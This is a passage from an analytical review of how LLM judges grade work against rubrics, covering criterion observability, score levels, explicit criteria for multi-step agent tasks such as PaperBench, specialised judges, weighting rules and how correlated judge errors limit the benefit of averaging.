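Two to five trained people had graded each of the student answers that Baumartz and colleagues used, so we can roughly compare observable criteria with less observable ones. Most of the medical criteria are about whether the answer mentions a particular diagnosis, symptom or treatment. The economics criteria include whether the argument is coherent and whether it reaches a clear conclusion.

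Human graders agreed at a level that Baumartz and colleagues consider at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine, but only 5 of 31 in economics. In a medical task about breathing problems on Mount Everest, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97 for one yes/no criterion about treatment and 0.44 for coherence.

This fits the idea that observable criteria are easier to agree on, but another yes/no criterion about treatment in the same task had an alpha of 0.08. Doctoral students graded the medical answers and student assistants graded the economics ones, so some of the gap between the subjects may come from the graders' expertise.

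A study by Emirtekin and Özarslan, which Baumartz and colleagues review, found the same tendency in LLM judges. The judges agreed with people more on criteria about facts and definitions than on criteria that required inference or awareness of context.

One way to make a criterion more observable is to add examples of what would meet it. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reports by AI research systems. The benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. One version of the rubrics included short examples in brackets, such as a relevant study or the name of a policy, and another left them out. The table compares a judge's pass/fail verdicts with those of human experts. Its last column is for a version in which a language model had rewritten the criteria and added its own qualifications and examples.

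| Research system under test | Macro F1 without examples | With examples | After rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

A longer criterion isn't necessarily clearer. The short examples helped a little every time, but the rewriting did far more harm than the examples did good. It brought agreement close to 0.5, the level two graders would reach by guessing at the same pass rate. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the experts graded against the original wording, as seems likely, the judge was applying somewhat different criteria from theirs.

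Baumartz and colleagues review two other studies that compared shorter and fuller grading instructions. Frohn and colleagues gave 11 language models short school answers in mathematics and English. The models' grades were more reliable with rating criteria than with the question alone, and examples helped further. Yoshida tried three versions of an essay rubric on four models. Three of the models agreed more with people when the rubric contained more information, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. The fourth did worse with the fuller rubric, perhaps because the prompt was longer.

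### Two score levels or three

Sharma and colleagues also compared two-level and three-level scores. With three levels, a report could satisfy, partially satisfy or not satisfy a criterion. For the two-level scores, they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Macro F1 between judges and experts was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three, depending on the judge and the research system. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous without making it better at telling reports apart.

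Part of the drop is due to the measure. Suppose two graders guess, and both use level $k$ for a share $p_k$ of their verdicts. They will both choose that level for a share $p_k^2$ of the items, so the expected F1 for the level is roughly

$$\frac{2p_k^2}{p_k + p_k} = p_k$$

The shares add up to 1, so the average over $K$ levels is $1/K$. Guessing therefore gives a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. We can correct for this in the same way that kappa corrects raw agreement:

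| | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, average over judges and systems | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 from guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Share of the possible improvement over guessing | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.14. This is only an approximation, but it suggests that about a quarter of the apparent harm comes from having three categories to match instead of two.

A more serious problem is that both rows of scores come from the same verdicts. The judges did not grade the reports again with only two options. Merging two levels can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If an expert chooses "partially satisfied" and the judge chooses "not satisfied", they disagree on the three-level scale but agree once those two levels are merged. The comparison shows that many of the disagreements involved the boundary between those two levels, but not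 whether a judge who has to choose between pass and fail would agree with experts more often.

Sharma and colleagues have a better case on usefulness. The three research systems rank in the same order with and without partial credit. Gemini met 67.7% of the criteria by weight with partial credit and 61.5% without, OpenAI 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity 56.6% and 48.7%. But three systems are only weak evidence that partial credit never changes a ranking. Partial credit could matter more to a company comparing two versions of the same agent.

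Disagreements on a finer scale are also often small. In *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of essays scored in half-point steps, two annotators gave the same overall score to 58.8% of the essays, differed by half a point on 36.0%, and differed by more on 5.2%. If an essay is worth almost a 3, one annotator might give it a 3 and the other a 2.5. Macro F1 would count that as a complete disagreement, while a measure that takes distance into account, such as the version of Krippendorff's alpha that Baumartz and colleagues use, would count it as a small one.

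Their economics data show that the choice of agreement measure can change which criterion looks more reliable. In a task about where a startup should relocate, graders counted the arguments in each answer on a scale from 0 to 4, and also decided, yes or no, whether the answer referred to the problem in the task. They were unanimous on 14.5% of the answers for the count and 57.9% for the yes/no question. But alpha was higher for the count, at 0.58 compared with 0.25. The graders agreed much more on which answers had more arguments than on the exact number.

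Baumartz and colleagues cite a study by Deng and colleagues in which models agreed with people less as criteria moved from yes/no to finer scales. Baumartz and colleagues saw no such decline in their own data, but only two of their criteria had more than two levels. So the case for pass/fail criteria is weaker than it appears from the ResearchRubrics figures. The case is strongest for a company that wants exact agreement on each verdict and weakest for one that wants to rank outputs.

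### Are overall scores harder for models than for people?

A human expert and an LLM judge might need different rubrics if people are good at overall judgments and models are good at narrow ones. Baumartz and colleagues discuss this possibility. They cite Emirtekin and Özarslan, who found that giving an overall score is harder than scoring separate criteria for a language model, but easier for people. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that people did well at holistic scoring and that language models significantly outperformed them at analytic scoring.

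This could be true because an overall score requires the grader to infer what the task called for and weigh strengths against weaknesses, and experienced graders can draw on earlier work in their field.

The data from Baumartz and colleagues seem to support the human half of the claim. Alpha for the overall score ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 across the eight tasks, higher than for many of the individual criteria. But the researchers calculated the overall scores by averaging each grader's other verdicts, and averaging hides disagreements. If one grader gives a point for the conclusion but not for the argument, and another does the opposite, they disagree on both criteria but get the same average.

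ICLE++ provides a more direct test because its annotators scored overall quality. They differed by more than half a point on 5.2% of essays, compared with 6–12% for all but two of the separate qualities. People seem to find the overall score a little easier to agree on, at least with these essays. The annotators also disagreed about questions specific to the separate qualities, such as whether an essay should score highly for a clear thesis if it makes the thesis obvious but never states it.

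The evidence about models is mixed, so it is too early to conclude that LLM judges can't give a good overall score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' overall grades sometimes agreed with human grades about as well as human raters agreed with one another. Llama also did better with the overall verdict on essay prompt 1 in the experiment by Huynh and colleagues. To settle this, researchers would need to have the same people and models give both kinds of score directly, which Baumartz and colleagues recommend as future work.

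### Which choice has the best evidence?

I think the evidence is strongest for changing how criteria are presented, specifically for giving the judge one yes/no question at a time. When Huynh and colleagues changed only this on the instruction-following task, tau rose from 0.167 to 0.464 with one judge and from 0.166 to 0.445 with the other. The main open questions are whether current models still need this help and why the effect was so much smaller on essays.

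Experiments on specificity and observability have to change the wording of the criteria, which can affect the results by itself. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that paraphrasing a rubric, which is supposed to preserve its level of detail, changed rankings little in Portuguese (tau 0.89) but much more in English (0.56). If a more specific rubric produces different rankings, some of the difference may therefore come from the new wording rather than the added detail.

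Most of the evidence for observability compares criteria on different subjects, but several studies agree, and the small gains from adding examples also support it. The evidence for specificity is weaker because of how Dhole produced the bad answers. The evidence for using two score levels rather than three comes from recoding one set of verdicts. Increasing the number of criteria has the least support. When Huynh and colleagues compared verdicts with human overall grades, GPT-4o's single overall verdict usually did at least as well as the combined verdicts.

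Separate prompts cost more because, with 25 criteria, the judge has to read the output and any source documents it needs 25 times. A company can find out whether the extra cost is worth it by running its existing criteria both separately and in a single prompt on work its experts have already graded.

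## Explicit criteria for multi-step agent tasks

In another run of the contract task, the agent takes 70 steps. At step 6 it opens the older purchasing policy, which lets a department head approve contracts up to €75,000, and notes that the department head can approve this €60,000 contract. At step 40 it finds the current policy, which lowers the limit to €50,000, and follows it from then on. But it never goes back to its note, so its recommendation cites the current policy and still wrongly names the department head as the approver.

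A judge that grades the run as a whole has to find the two steps where the agent read a policy, and link the approver in the final text to a note from more than 60 steps earlier. It also has to weigh the early error against the agent's partial recovery and decide how good a run must be to pass. Any broad criterion leaves the judge to weigh errors and set a threshold, but finding and linking evidence also gets harder as the record gets longer. Xu and colleagues observe that decisions in digital office work often depend on evidence in related files and on what earlier actions have changed, so a step that looks sensible on its own may be a mistake.

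*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang et al., 2025) cites a test in which even the strongest model reached only 11% accuracy when it had to detect, locate and classify errors in agents' trajectories all at once. It also cites work in which LLM judges overestimated how often agents had succeeded and missed important details in long trajectories.

### The argument for explicit criteria

The writer of an explicit criterion can do some of the finding and linking in advance. For example, the company could use "It names the finance director as the person who must approve the contract." The writer has already found the current policy and compared its limit with the price, so the judge only has to check whether the recommendation names the finance director as the approver.

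The argument for grading long tasks this way relies on three claims:

- The criteria together cover what matters about the task.
- A judge decides a narrow criterion correctly more often than it decides whether the whole run was good.
- The judge can see the evidence that each criterion requires.

Explicit criteria should make grading more accurate if the rubric covers everything important, each narrow question can be answered without expert judgment, the judge sees the evidence it needs, and a sensible rule combines the verdicts. Any of the first three conditions could fail. For example, the deciding fact might be in a file that the judge never opens.

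### How PaperBench divides a task

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a very large task in *PaperBench*. An AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to reproduce its results without seeing the original authors' code or the grading rubric. It submits its code with a script that runs everything. The researchers run the script on a fresh machine, so the agent cannot copy in the paper's numbers, and then an LLM judge grades the code and the results.

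The benchmark covers 20 papers, each with a tree-shaped rubric. At the top is a broad requirement, such as that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. Below it are the separate contributions, and below those are more specific outcomes, such as training a named model with the settings the paper gives. Starace and colleagues kept dividing the requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each final item, or leaf, in less than 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails each leaf, and the score for each higher item is a weighted average of the scores directly below it.

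There are 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper, though the number ranges from 69 to 1,963. They come in three types, and the judge sees different files for each:

| Type of leaf | What the judge decides | What it sees, besides documentation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code appear to implement this correctly? | Source code and the script | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did this happen when the script ran? | Source code, the script and its log | 4,076 |
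| Result match | Do the results agree with this finding in the paper? | The script, its log and the files it produced | 566 |

For one paper on forecasting what a model will forget, a result-match leaf requires that removing one term from the method lowers the method's average score in every setup. An execution leaf requires that the code for testing the method without that term has run and recorded the scores.

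If the rubric had only result-match leaves, an agent that wrote most of the code correctly but failed at the end would score zero, even though matching all the results is in principle enough to show that a submission has replicated the paper. Code-development leaves alone would not be enough either, because nobody can reliably tell whether complicated code is correct without running it.

The rubrics also supply missing information. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric and clarified points the paper leaves vague. For some papers, the judge gets extra reference material that the agent doesn't.

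Each rubric took many tens of hours of work over several weeks, from the first reading of the paper to final approval. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, and the models they tried could not reliably write one from start to finish. They say that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid.

### Can a model judge the leaves?

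To measure how well a model applies these rubrics, Starace and colleagues built a second test, JudgeEval. They took partial replications of five papers, graded every leaf by hand and compared the judges' verdicts with their own. The judges graded each leaf separately. If a submission was too long to read at once, the judge ranked the files by relevance to the leaf and read only the top ten.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
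|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

The researchers chose o3-mini as the most cost-effective judge. They estimate that a human expert would need 12 hours and cost $1,200.

The judge's accuracy depended on the type of leaf:

| Type of leaf | F1, o3-mini | F1, random guessing | Share of the possible improvement over guessing |
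|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Execution | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Result match | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

All five models did best on result-match leaves. Every leaf is specific to one paper and subject to the same 15-minute rule, so the types differ mainly in how observable the answer is. For a result-match leaf, the judge compares recorded numbers with a statement about them. For a code-development leaf, it has to read the code and work out whether the code would do the right thing. The types also differ in the files the judge sees and probably in how often submissions pass, so observability may not explain the whole difference in performance. Still, dividing a task into small pieces doesn't make every piece easy to judge. Only 7% of the leaves are result-match, while 44% are code-development.

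Starace and colleagues warn that their judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on different runs. They had not tested it on submissions designed to fool it. In JudgeEval, the researchers' own grades also count as correct, but experts can disagree even about explicit requirements. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a 2024 study of AI systems that write software, three experts spent an estimated 58 hours deciding whether the systems had met each listed requirement, then needed another 28.5 hours of discussion to agree on the verdicts. They had started with minimal instructions, so more preparation might have saved some of that time.

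JudgeEval doesn't compare these verdicts with a judge's overall verdict on the same submissions, so it can't show that the division helped. A small experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing this. Starace and colleagues merged everything below the third level of a rubric, so the judge gave one score to each whole branch. Grading cost a tenth as much, and the final score for one submission stayed close to the score from the full rubric. They call this preliminary and mention other cases where it worked badly. Two final scores can also agree because errors on different branches cancel out, which would be a problem for a developer who wants to know what went wrong. It is still unknown whether better judges can grade well with less division.

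### Results from newer judges

The models in JudgeEval date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest recent comparison is *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting emails and listings. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, opens the files that the agent created or changed and decides one narrow yes/no criterion at a time.

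People graded a sample of the same decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%), with a kappa of 0.75. Macro F1, calculated from the published counts, is 0.88. JudgeEval's F1 seems to be a similar measure, since random guessing scores about 0.5, so the newer result is only slightly better than o3-mini's 0.83 on JudgeEval. The tasks are too different for this comparison to measure progress, but the judge evidently still makes errors even with explicit criteria and a much stronger model.

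The judge's fails were also less reliable than its passes. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes, but only 64 of its 80 fails. A developer who looked into every fail would find that one in five was the judge's mistake. On criteria about safety, such as whether the agent kept private information out of an email, people confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails.

*CXBench* (2026), which tests whether customer-service agents follow required procedures, has the opposite problem. Its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a verdict on each whole trajectory, and an expert reviewed 120 of these verdicts. The expert upheld 83 of the judge's 87 fails, but also failed 10 of the 33 trajectories the judge had passed.

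| | Verdicts compared | Agreement | Kappa | Judge's passes that people confirmed | Judge's fails that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, one criterion at a time | 278 | 89.9% | 0.75 | 94% | 80% |
| CXBench, whole trajectory | 120 | 88.3% | 0.69 | 70% | 95% |

This pattern makes sense if a judge grading a whole trajectory tends to overlook violations, while a judge given one narrow criterion applies it too literally. However, the two benchmarks use different models and tasks, and their samples have different pass rates. CXBench also used these 120 trajectories to improve the judge, so its figures may be too favourable.

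Two other benchmarks report higher agreement. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.93 between an LLM judge and human experts on 50 tasks. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which tests agents on financial work, kappa was 0.87 between the judge and the experts and 0.93 between the two experts. These two experts agreed much more than those in PRBench, whose kappa was 0.589, so experts can agree closely about long tasks, at least under some rubrics.

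Explicit criteria have not made judges equally strict, either. The judge in *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets, with an average of 96 verdicts per spreadsheet in the sample that experts checked. A stronger model regraded 303 attempts and marked more criteria as failed, though the three agents stayed in the same order. In *OmniaBench* (2026), five models graded the same trajectories against the same rubrics. They were unanimous on 86.3% of the verdicts, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was only 0.573.

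### Dividing the record

PaperBench splits the requirements into leaves and also narrows down the files the judge reads for each one. A developer could do either without the other. For example, a judge could read one step of a trajectory and just rate how good it is, or it could read the entire trajectory with a detailed list of criteria.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested these separately with AI research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They had a language model plant one fault in an agent's trajectory or report, changing nothing else. An altered trajectory might show the agent repeating a search without building on what it had already found, and one altered report has two citation numbers swapped. Human reviewers checked that each fault was present in the altered version and absent from the original. There are 472 pairs of original and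 altered versions: 140 with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in its final report.

The judge scores both versions and is correct only if it gives the original a higher score. The researchers varied whether the judge rated the whole trajectory or report, or just the part with the fault. They also varied whether it gave one overall score or averaged its scores on several rubric dimensions, which for a reasoning step are relevance, quality and contribution. The table gives the percentage of pairs the judge got right.

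| Fault in | Judge | Whole, one score | Whole, rubric | Part, one score | Part, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 0.7 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| Reasoning | Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 21.4 |
| Reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning | GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Report | Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 14.5 | 25.4 | 34.0 |
| Report | Qwen3-32B | 14.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
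| Report | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 56.9 |
| Report | GPT-5.4 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 |

Showing the judge only the relevant part helped in all 16 comparisons, by between 3 and 34 percentage points. Rubric dimensions helped every judge with reports, but with reasoning they helped only GPT-5.4, and only when it rated the whole trajectory. The weaker judges got worse. Given a single step, Qwen3-32B answered correctly on 48 of the 140 pairs with one overall score and on only 30 with the rubric. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that a rubric gives the judge more to do, because the judge has to tell similar dimensions apart and score each consistently while following a long trajectory. A weak judge may do this so badly that the extra scores are mostly noise.

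There are good reasons to discount the size of the first effect. The researchers gave the judge the exact step or passage with the planted fault, so it didn't have to find it. In practice, a developer wouldn't know where the fault was and would have to grade all 70 steps in the contract run, pay for 70 readings, and deal with any sound steps that the judge marked down. This experiment doesn't measure how often the judge would mark down sound steps.

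Some of the faults are also tiny, such as changing "admits" to "admit" in a long report. A judge could reasonably give both versions 8 out of 10, since one grammatical slip hardly affects the quality of the report, but the study counts this as a miss. Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right when it rated whole trajectories. Guessing would almost certainly have got some right, so the model presumably gave both versions the same score nearly every time. The low figures for whole trajectories therefore show that overall scores are insensitive to a single fault, not that judges prefer the faulty version.

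The rubric has the judge rate broad dimensions, "relevance" and "quality", from 1 to 5, which leaves about as much to the judge's own standard as an overall score does. A criterion in the style of PaperBench would say what a good search at this point has to look for. The experiment is a reason not to add general dimensions when grading trajectories, especially with a weak judge, but it doesn't show whether explicit criteria would help.

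### Several judges with one job each

Jia and colleagues split the criteria among separate judges, each covering a different way an agent can go wrong. For instance, one judge checks whether the agent followed its plan, and another checks whether it called its tools correctly. Each judge reads the whole trajectory except for repeated messages, which software removes first.

They tested six of these judges on 59 trajectories in which people had already labelled 281 errors. Together, the judges found 267 of them, or 95%. A single judge that looked for every kind of error found 154, or 55%. The gap was largest for less serious errors:

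| Impact of the error | Six specialised judges | One general judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 46 of 57 | 13 of 57 |
| Medium | 92 of 95 | 39 of 95 |
| High | 129 of 129 | 102 of 129 |

It would be a mistake to credit all of this to narrower criteria. An error counts as found if any of the six judges flags it, so the group has six chances and the general judge has one. Suppose six identical general judges each caught 40% of the errors, independently of one another. The chance that all six miss an error is then

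$$0.6^6 \approx 0.05$$

and together they would also find 95%. Real judges that share a model tend to miss the same errors, so repetition would help less than this. But a fair comparison would run the general judge six times and pool its findings. The specialised judges also had one or two worked examples each from the other half of the same dataset, and the researchers had refined their prompts over several rounds.

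False alarms matter as much as missed errors here, because a judge that flagged every step would find all 281 errors. Jia and colleagues report each judge's precision, which normally means the share of its flags that are correct. It ranges from 0.37 for the judge of plan quality to 0.88 for the judge of tool calls. However, the published figures are consistent only if the researchers counted just the 281 labelled errors. For example, the judge of tool calls flagged 124 of the 128 errors of its own type and 17 errors of other types. It therefore classified 260 of the 281 correctly, which matches the reported accuracy of 0.925. A "false alarm" in this count is a real error that belonged to a different judge, and flags on steps with nothing wrong are left out.

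There is some indirect evidence that this happens. People also scored each trajectory for efficiency on a three-point scale, and the efficiency judge matched their scores on only 36% of trajectories. The researchers suspect that it marks agents down for problems unrelated to efficiency. This judge was also the most consistent of the six across five runs.

Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, a data company that benefits if customers believe its agents are well tested. They also tried two of the judges on Snowflake's own agent. One matched human scores on 13 of 17 trajectories and the other on 15, but 17 trajectories are too few to support a firm conclusion. But the researchers have published their prompts, so others can check the main result.

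One result in the comparison supports giving a judge more information about the record. When the general judge received a description of how the agent was built, the number of errors it could trace to the right place in the trajectory rose from 87 to 138, although the total it found barely changed, from 151 to 154. A company can write such a description once and reuse it for every task, which takes much less work than writing new criteria.

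### Faults that no single criterion covers

The claim that criteria can cover everything that matters is the hardest to test. PaperBench's rubric trees are supposed to guarantee that a submission satisfying every item under a requirement also satisfies the requirement itself. The rubric writers and the papers' original authors checked this by hand. Research papers suit this method because their results are written down and the people who produced them can say which ones matter. Even so, Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes.

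Judging parts worked better overall in the experiment by Wang, He and colleagues, but judging the whole run worked better for two kinds of fault. One was shallow reflection, in which the agent keeps summarising what it has found without noticing the gaps or changing its search. The other was drift from the question, in which each paragraph of a report may look relevant while the report as a whole answers a different question. A list of criteria for the contract task could include "It answers whether to renew", but it's hard to write a criterion in advance for every way an agent might drift.

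Criteria about the agent's steps can also penalize a valid alternative route. In the contract run, opening the old policy at step 6 did no harm in itself. The mistake that mattered was the wrong approver in the recommendation, which a judge can check without reading the trajectory. A company needs criteria about the steps only when it cares how the agent got there, for example because the agent must not open salary files.

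Finally, the record that the judge reads may not contain the deciding evidence. The judge in FINCOSMOS agreed closely with experts, but it read only the agent's conversation and report. It missed what the researchers call silent failures, which show up in neither. Only programs that inspected what the agent had delivered could catch them. More detailed criteria would not have helped, because the judge did not have the evidence it needed to apply them.

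## Combining many verdicts into one score

Suppose the judge has all the evidence it needs and gets every verdict right. The company still has to turn a list of verdicts into one decision. Here are some invented verdicts on a recommendation that names the wrong approver:

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It states the notice deadline in the contract. | Met |
| It states the price and length of the proposed renewal. | Met |
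| It cites the current purchasing policy. | Met |
| It compares the price with a quote less than three months old. | Met |
| It reports the €900 double charge. | Unmet |
| It names the finance director as the person who must approve the contract. | Unmet |

Is this good enough to use? A weighted average adds up the weights of the criteria that the work meets and divides by the total weight. If $v_k$ is 1 when the work meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the score is

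$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Under a threshold rule, the work passes if this score reaches some minimum, such as 60%. An all-must-pass rule requires it to meet every criterion, whatever the weights. The table shows both rules, first with equal weights and then with the approver criterion weighted five times as heavily as any other.

| Rule | Equal weights | Approver has a weight of 5 |
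|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Threshold of 60% | Pass | Fail |
| All must pass | Fail | Fail |

A buyer who expects the legal team to correct the approver might choose equal weights. A finance director who has seen contracts signed without authority might choose unequal ones. They agree on all six verdicts but disagree about whether the recommendation passes. After "The recommendation is sound" is split into narrow criteria, part of their disagreement is about which weights and threshold to use.

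Pareto dominance avoids weights by ranking one piece of work above another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. This often gives no winner. If two agent runs each meet any given criterion half the time, independently, one dominates the other in 41% of comparisons with 5 criteria and 0.6% with 20. Dominance would be more common among real runs, since a good agent tends to be good at most things, but a more detailed rubric still makes the rule less useful.

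### Choosing the weights

When all weights are positive, a response loses points only by failing to meet a criterion. A recommendation that meets all six criteria but also advises terms the company's policy forbids would get a perfect score. The framework by Rao and Callison-Burch gives each listed mistake a negative weight, divides the total score by the sum of the positive weights, and raises any negative result to zero. Someone still has to choose the size of each penalty. If forbidden terms carry a weight of −4 and the six criteria carry 1 each, the recommendation scores (6 − 4)/6, or 0.33.

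The company also needs a rule for criteria that the judge marks "cannot assess". By default, the framework leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose the judge can't open the policy file, so it can't assess the criterion about the approver. With equal weights, the score rises from 4/6 (67%) to 4/5 (80%), and the recommendation passes a threshold of 70%. Counting the criterion as unmet would keep the score at 67%. Neither choice is obviously right, but under the default an agent can score higher because the judge couldn't read the evidence.

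One way to choose weights is to estimate them from experts' overall grades. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with student answers to four chemistry questions. They knew which criteria each answer met and its total mark, but not how many points each criterion was worth, so they looked for the weights that best reproduced the totals. On three of the four questions, these weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks.

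On the fourth question they explained only 54%. Thirteen students had full marks even though the graders had ticked none of the individual criteria, because they had flagged the whole answer as correct. A weighted average would give those students zero. The graders had also adjusted 51 of the 298 marks by hand. If a company tries this on its own experts' grades, a poor fit suggests that the experts are grading something the criteria leave out or aren't using the criteria at all. Huynh and colleagues found a milder mismatch when they weighted their experts' yes/no answers equally.

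Overlapping criteria can also change the weights by accident. One chemistry question gives 2 points for fully explaining a relationship and 1 point for partially explaining it. Full marks come to about 8 points, the total without the partial-credit item, so the human graders seem to have treated the two as alternatives. The judge considered each separately and matched the human verdict on partial credit for only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where the graders had not. Good answers likely earned both because a full explanation also contains a partial one.

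### When many verdicts reduce noise

Averaging verdicts can produce a score more accurate than the individual verdicts, since a mistaken pass on one criterion can cancel a mistaken fail on another. How much averaging helps depends on whether the mistakes are independent.

Let the error on a criterion be the judge's verdict minus the correct one, so that it is +1 for a mistaken pass, −1 for a mistaken fail and 0 otherwise. Suppose the errors average out to zero, each has variance $s^2$, and any two have correlation $r$. The sum of $n$ errors has variance $ns^2$ from the errors themselves and $n(n-1)rs^2$ from the pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

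$$\frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

The table uses $s = 0.3$, which describes a judge that is wrong on 9% of verdicts, because every mistake has a squared error of 1 and $s^2 = 0.09$. It shows the standard deviation of the average, which is roughly the typical distance between the final score and the correct one.

| Number of criteria | Independent errors ($r = 0$) | Correlated errors ($r = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
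| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.180 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.147 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.137 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.134 |

If the errors in the verdicts have a correlation of $r = 0.2$, the noise in the combined score cannot fall below $s\sqrt{r} = 0.134$, where $s$ is the noise in a single verdict, however many criteria are added. Five independent verdicts would give the same noise. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few criteria.

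The 0.2 is only an illustration, but there are reasons to expect correlated errors. A judge that opens the old purchasing policy will get the approver wrong, and perhaps also the number of quotes required. A good first impression can make a judge too generous on every criterion. Splitting one criterion into five near-copies improves accuracy little, because the verdicts are likely to be wrong together. Unequal weights also limit the benefit of combining verdicts. If the approver has half the total weight, one wrong verdict on it moves the score by 0.5.

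### Errors in one direction

The calculation assumes that mistaken passes and mistaken fails balance out. If a judge is lenient, its average score will be too high however many criteria there are.

Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash suggests that disagreements between judges don't always cancel out when verdicts are combined. The two judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. Gemini passed the criterion and Claude failed it in 452 of those cases, and the reverse happened in the other 148. If the direction had been random, their overall pass rates would usually have been within two percentage points of each other, but Gemini's was 11 points higher. Nobody checked the disputed verdicts independently, so we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

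A constant difference in strictness between judges wouldn't distort comparisons between systems. But Gemini scored OpenAI's research system 15 points higher than Claude did, Google's 12 points higher and xAI's only 4 points higher. Google's system led OpenAI's by 7.3 points with Claude as the judge, a statistically significant gap, and by 3.9 points with Gemini, which wasn't significant.

Averaging still helped. Both judges put the three systems in the same order overall, although they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 questions, not many more than the 11 or so expected by chance.

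Asking about one criterion at a time may reduce differences in strictness between judges. In *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three judges graded the same model's answers to a set of instructions. When they checked all the criteria in one prompt and gave no reasoning, the share they counted as met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate prompts and reasoning, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. A company with a pass mark of 70% would still pass or fail the same model depending on the judge.

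### Do more judges help?

A company could have several judges grade each criterion and combine their verdicts. The same formula applies, with $n$ as the number of judges, so the benefit again depends on whether the judges make different mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges that write an explanation for each verdict. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All five judges graded work from public datasets that already had human grades.

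The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of work graded mainly on scales, then checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on the same 84 items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so, given each judge's usual verdicts on that criterion. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The exception was one set of learner essays, where the LLM judges repeated the Decider's errors no more often than expected.

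Some of these errors may be reasonable answers that the judges all gave but most of the human graders rejected. Jev made 72 confident mistakes on work that several people had graded, and in 62 of those cases the people had disagreed with each other. But if a company wants scores to match its experts' majority view, a second judge would usually confirm the first one's mistake. In the study, taking the median of several judges' verdicts never clearly beat the best single judge.

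A weak judge can also make a panel worse. In an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch on chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash alone matched the reference labels 60.4% of the time, but adding two weaker models and taking a majority vote lowered this to 57.1%.

Voting also requires choosing whether a criterion counts as met when most judges pass it, when all do, or when any does, and the framework supports all three rules. For Claude and Gemini in the earlier comparison, switching from "all" to "any" would change the 600 disputed verdicts from unmet to met and raise the overall pass rate by 21 points.

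### When one mistake decides the result

Under an all-must-pass rule, errors on different criteria can't cancel. Suppose each verdict is right 95% of the time, independently, and a flawless recommendation faces 20 criteria. The chance that it passes is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Under the strict rule, nearly two thirds of flawless recommendations would fail because of the judge's mistakes. Under a weighted average, they would average 0.95, which is slightly unfair but much less damaging. The strict rule is good at keeping out bad work, though. A recommendation that truly fails one criterion passes only when the judge makes a mistake on that criterion and no other, which happens about 2% of the time.

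Correlated errors help here, although they make an average less accurate. When a judge's mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, more runs have none.

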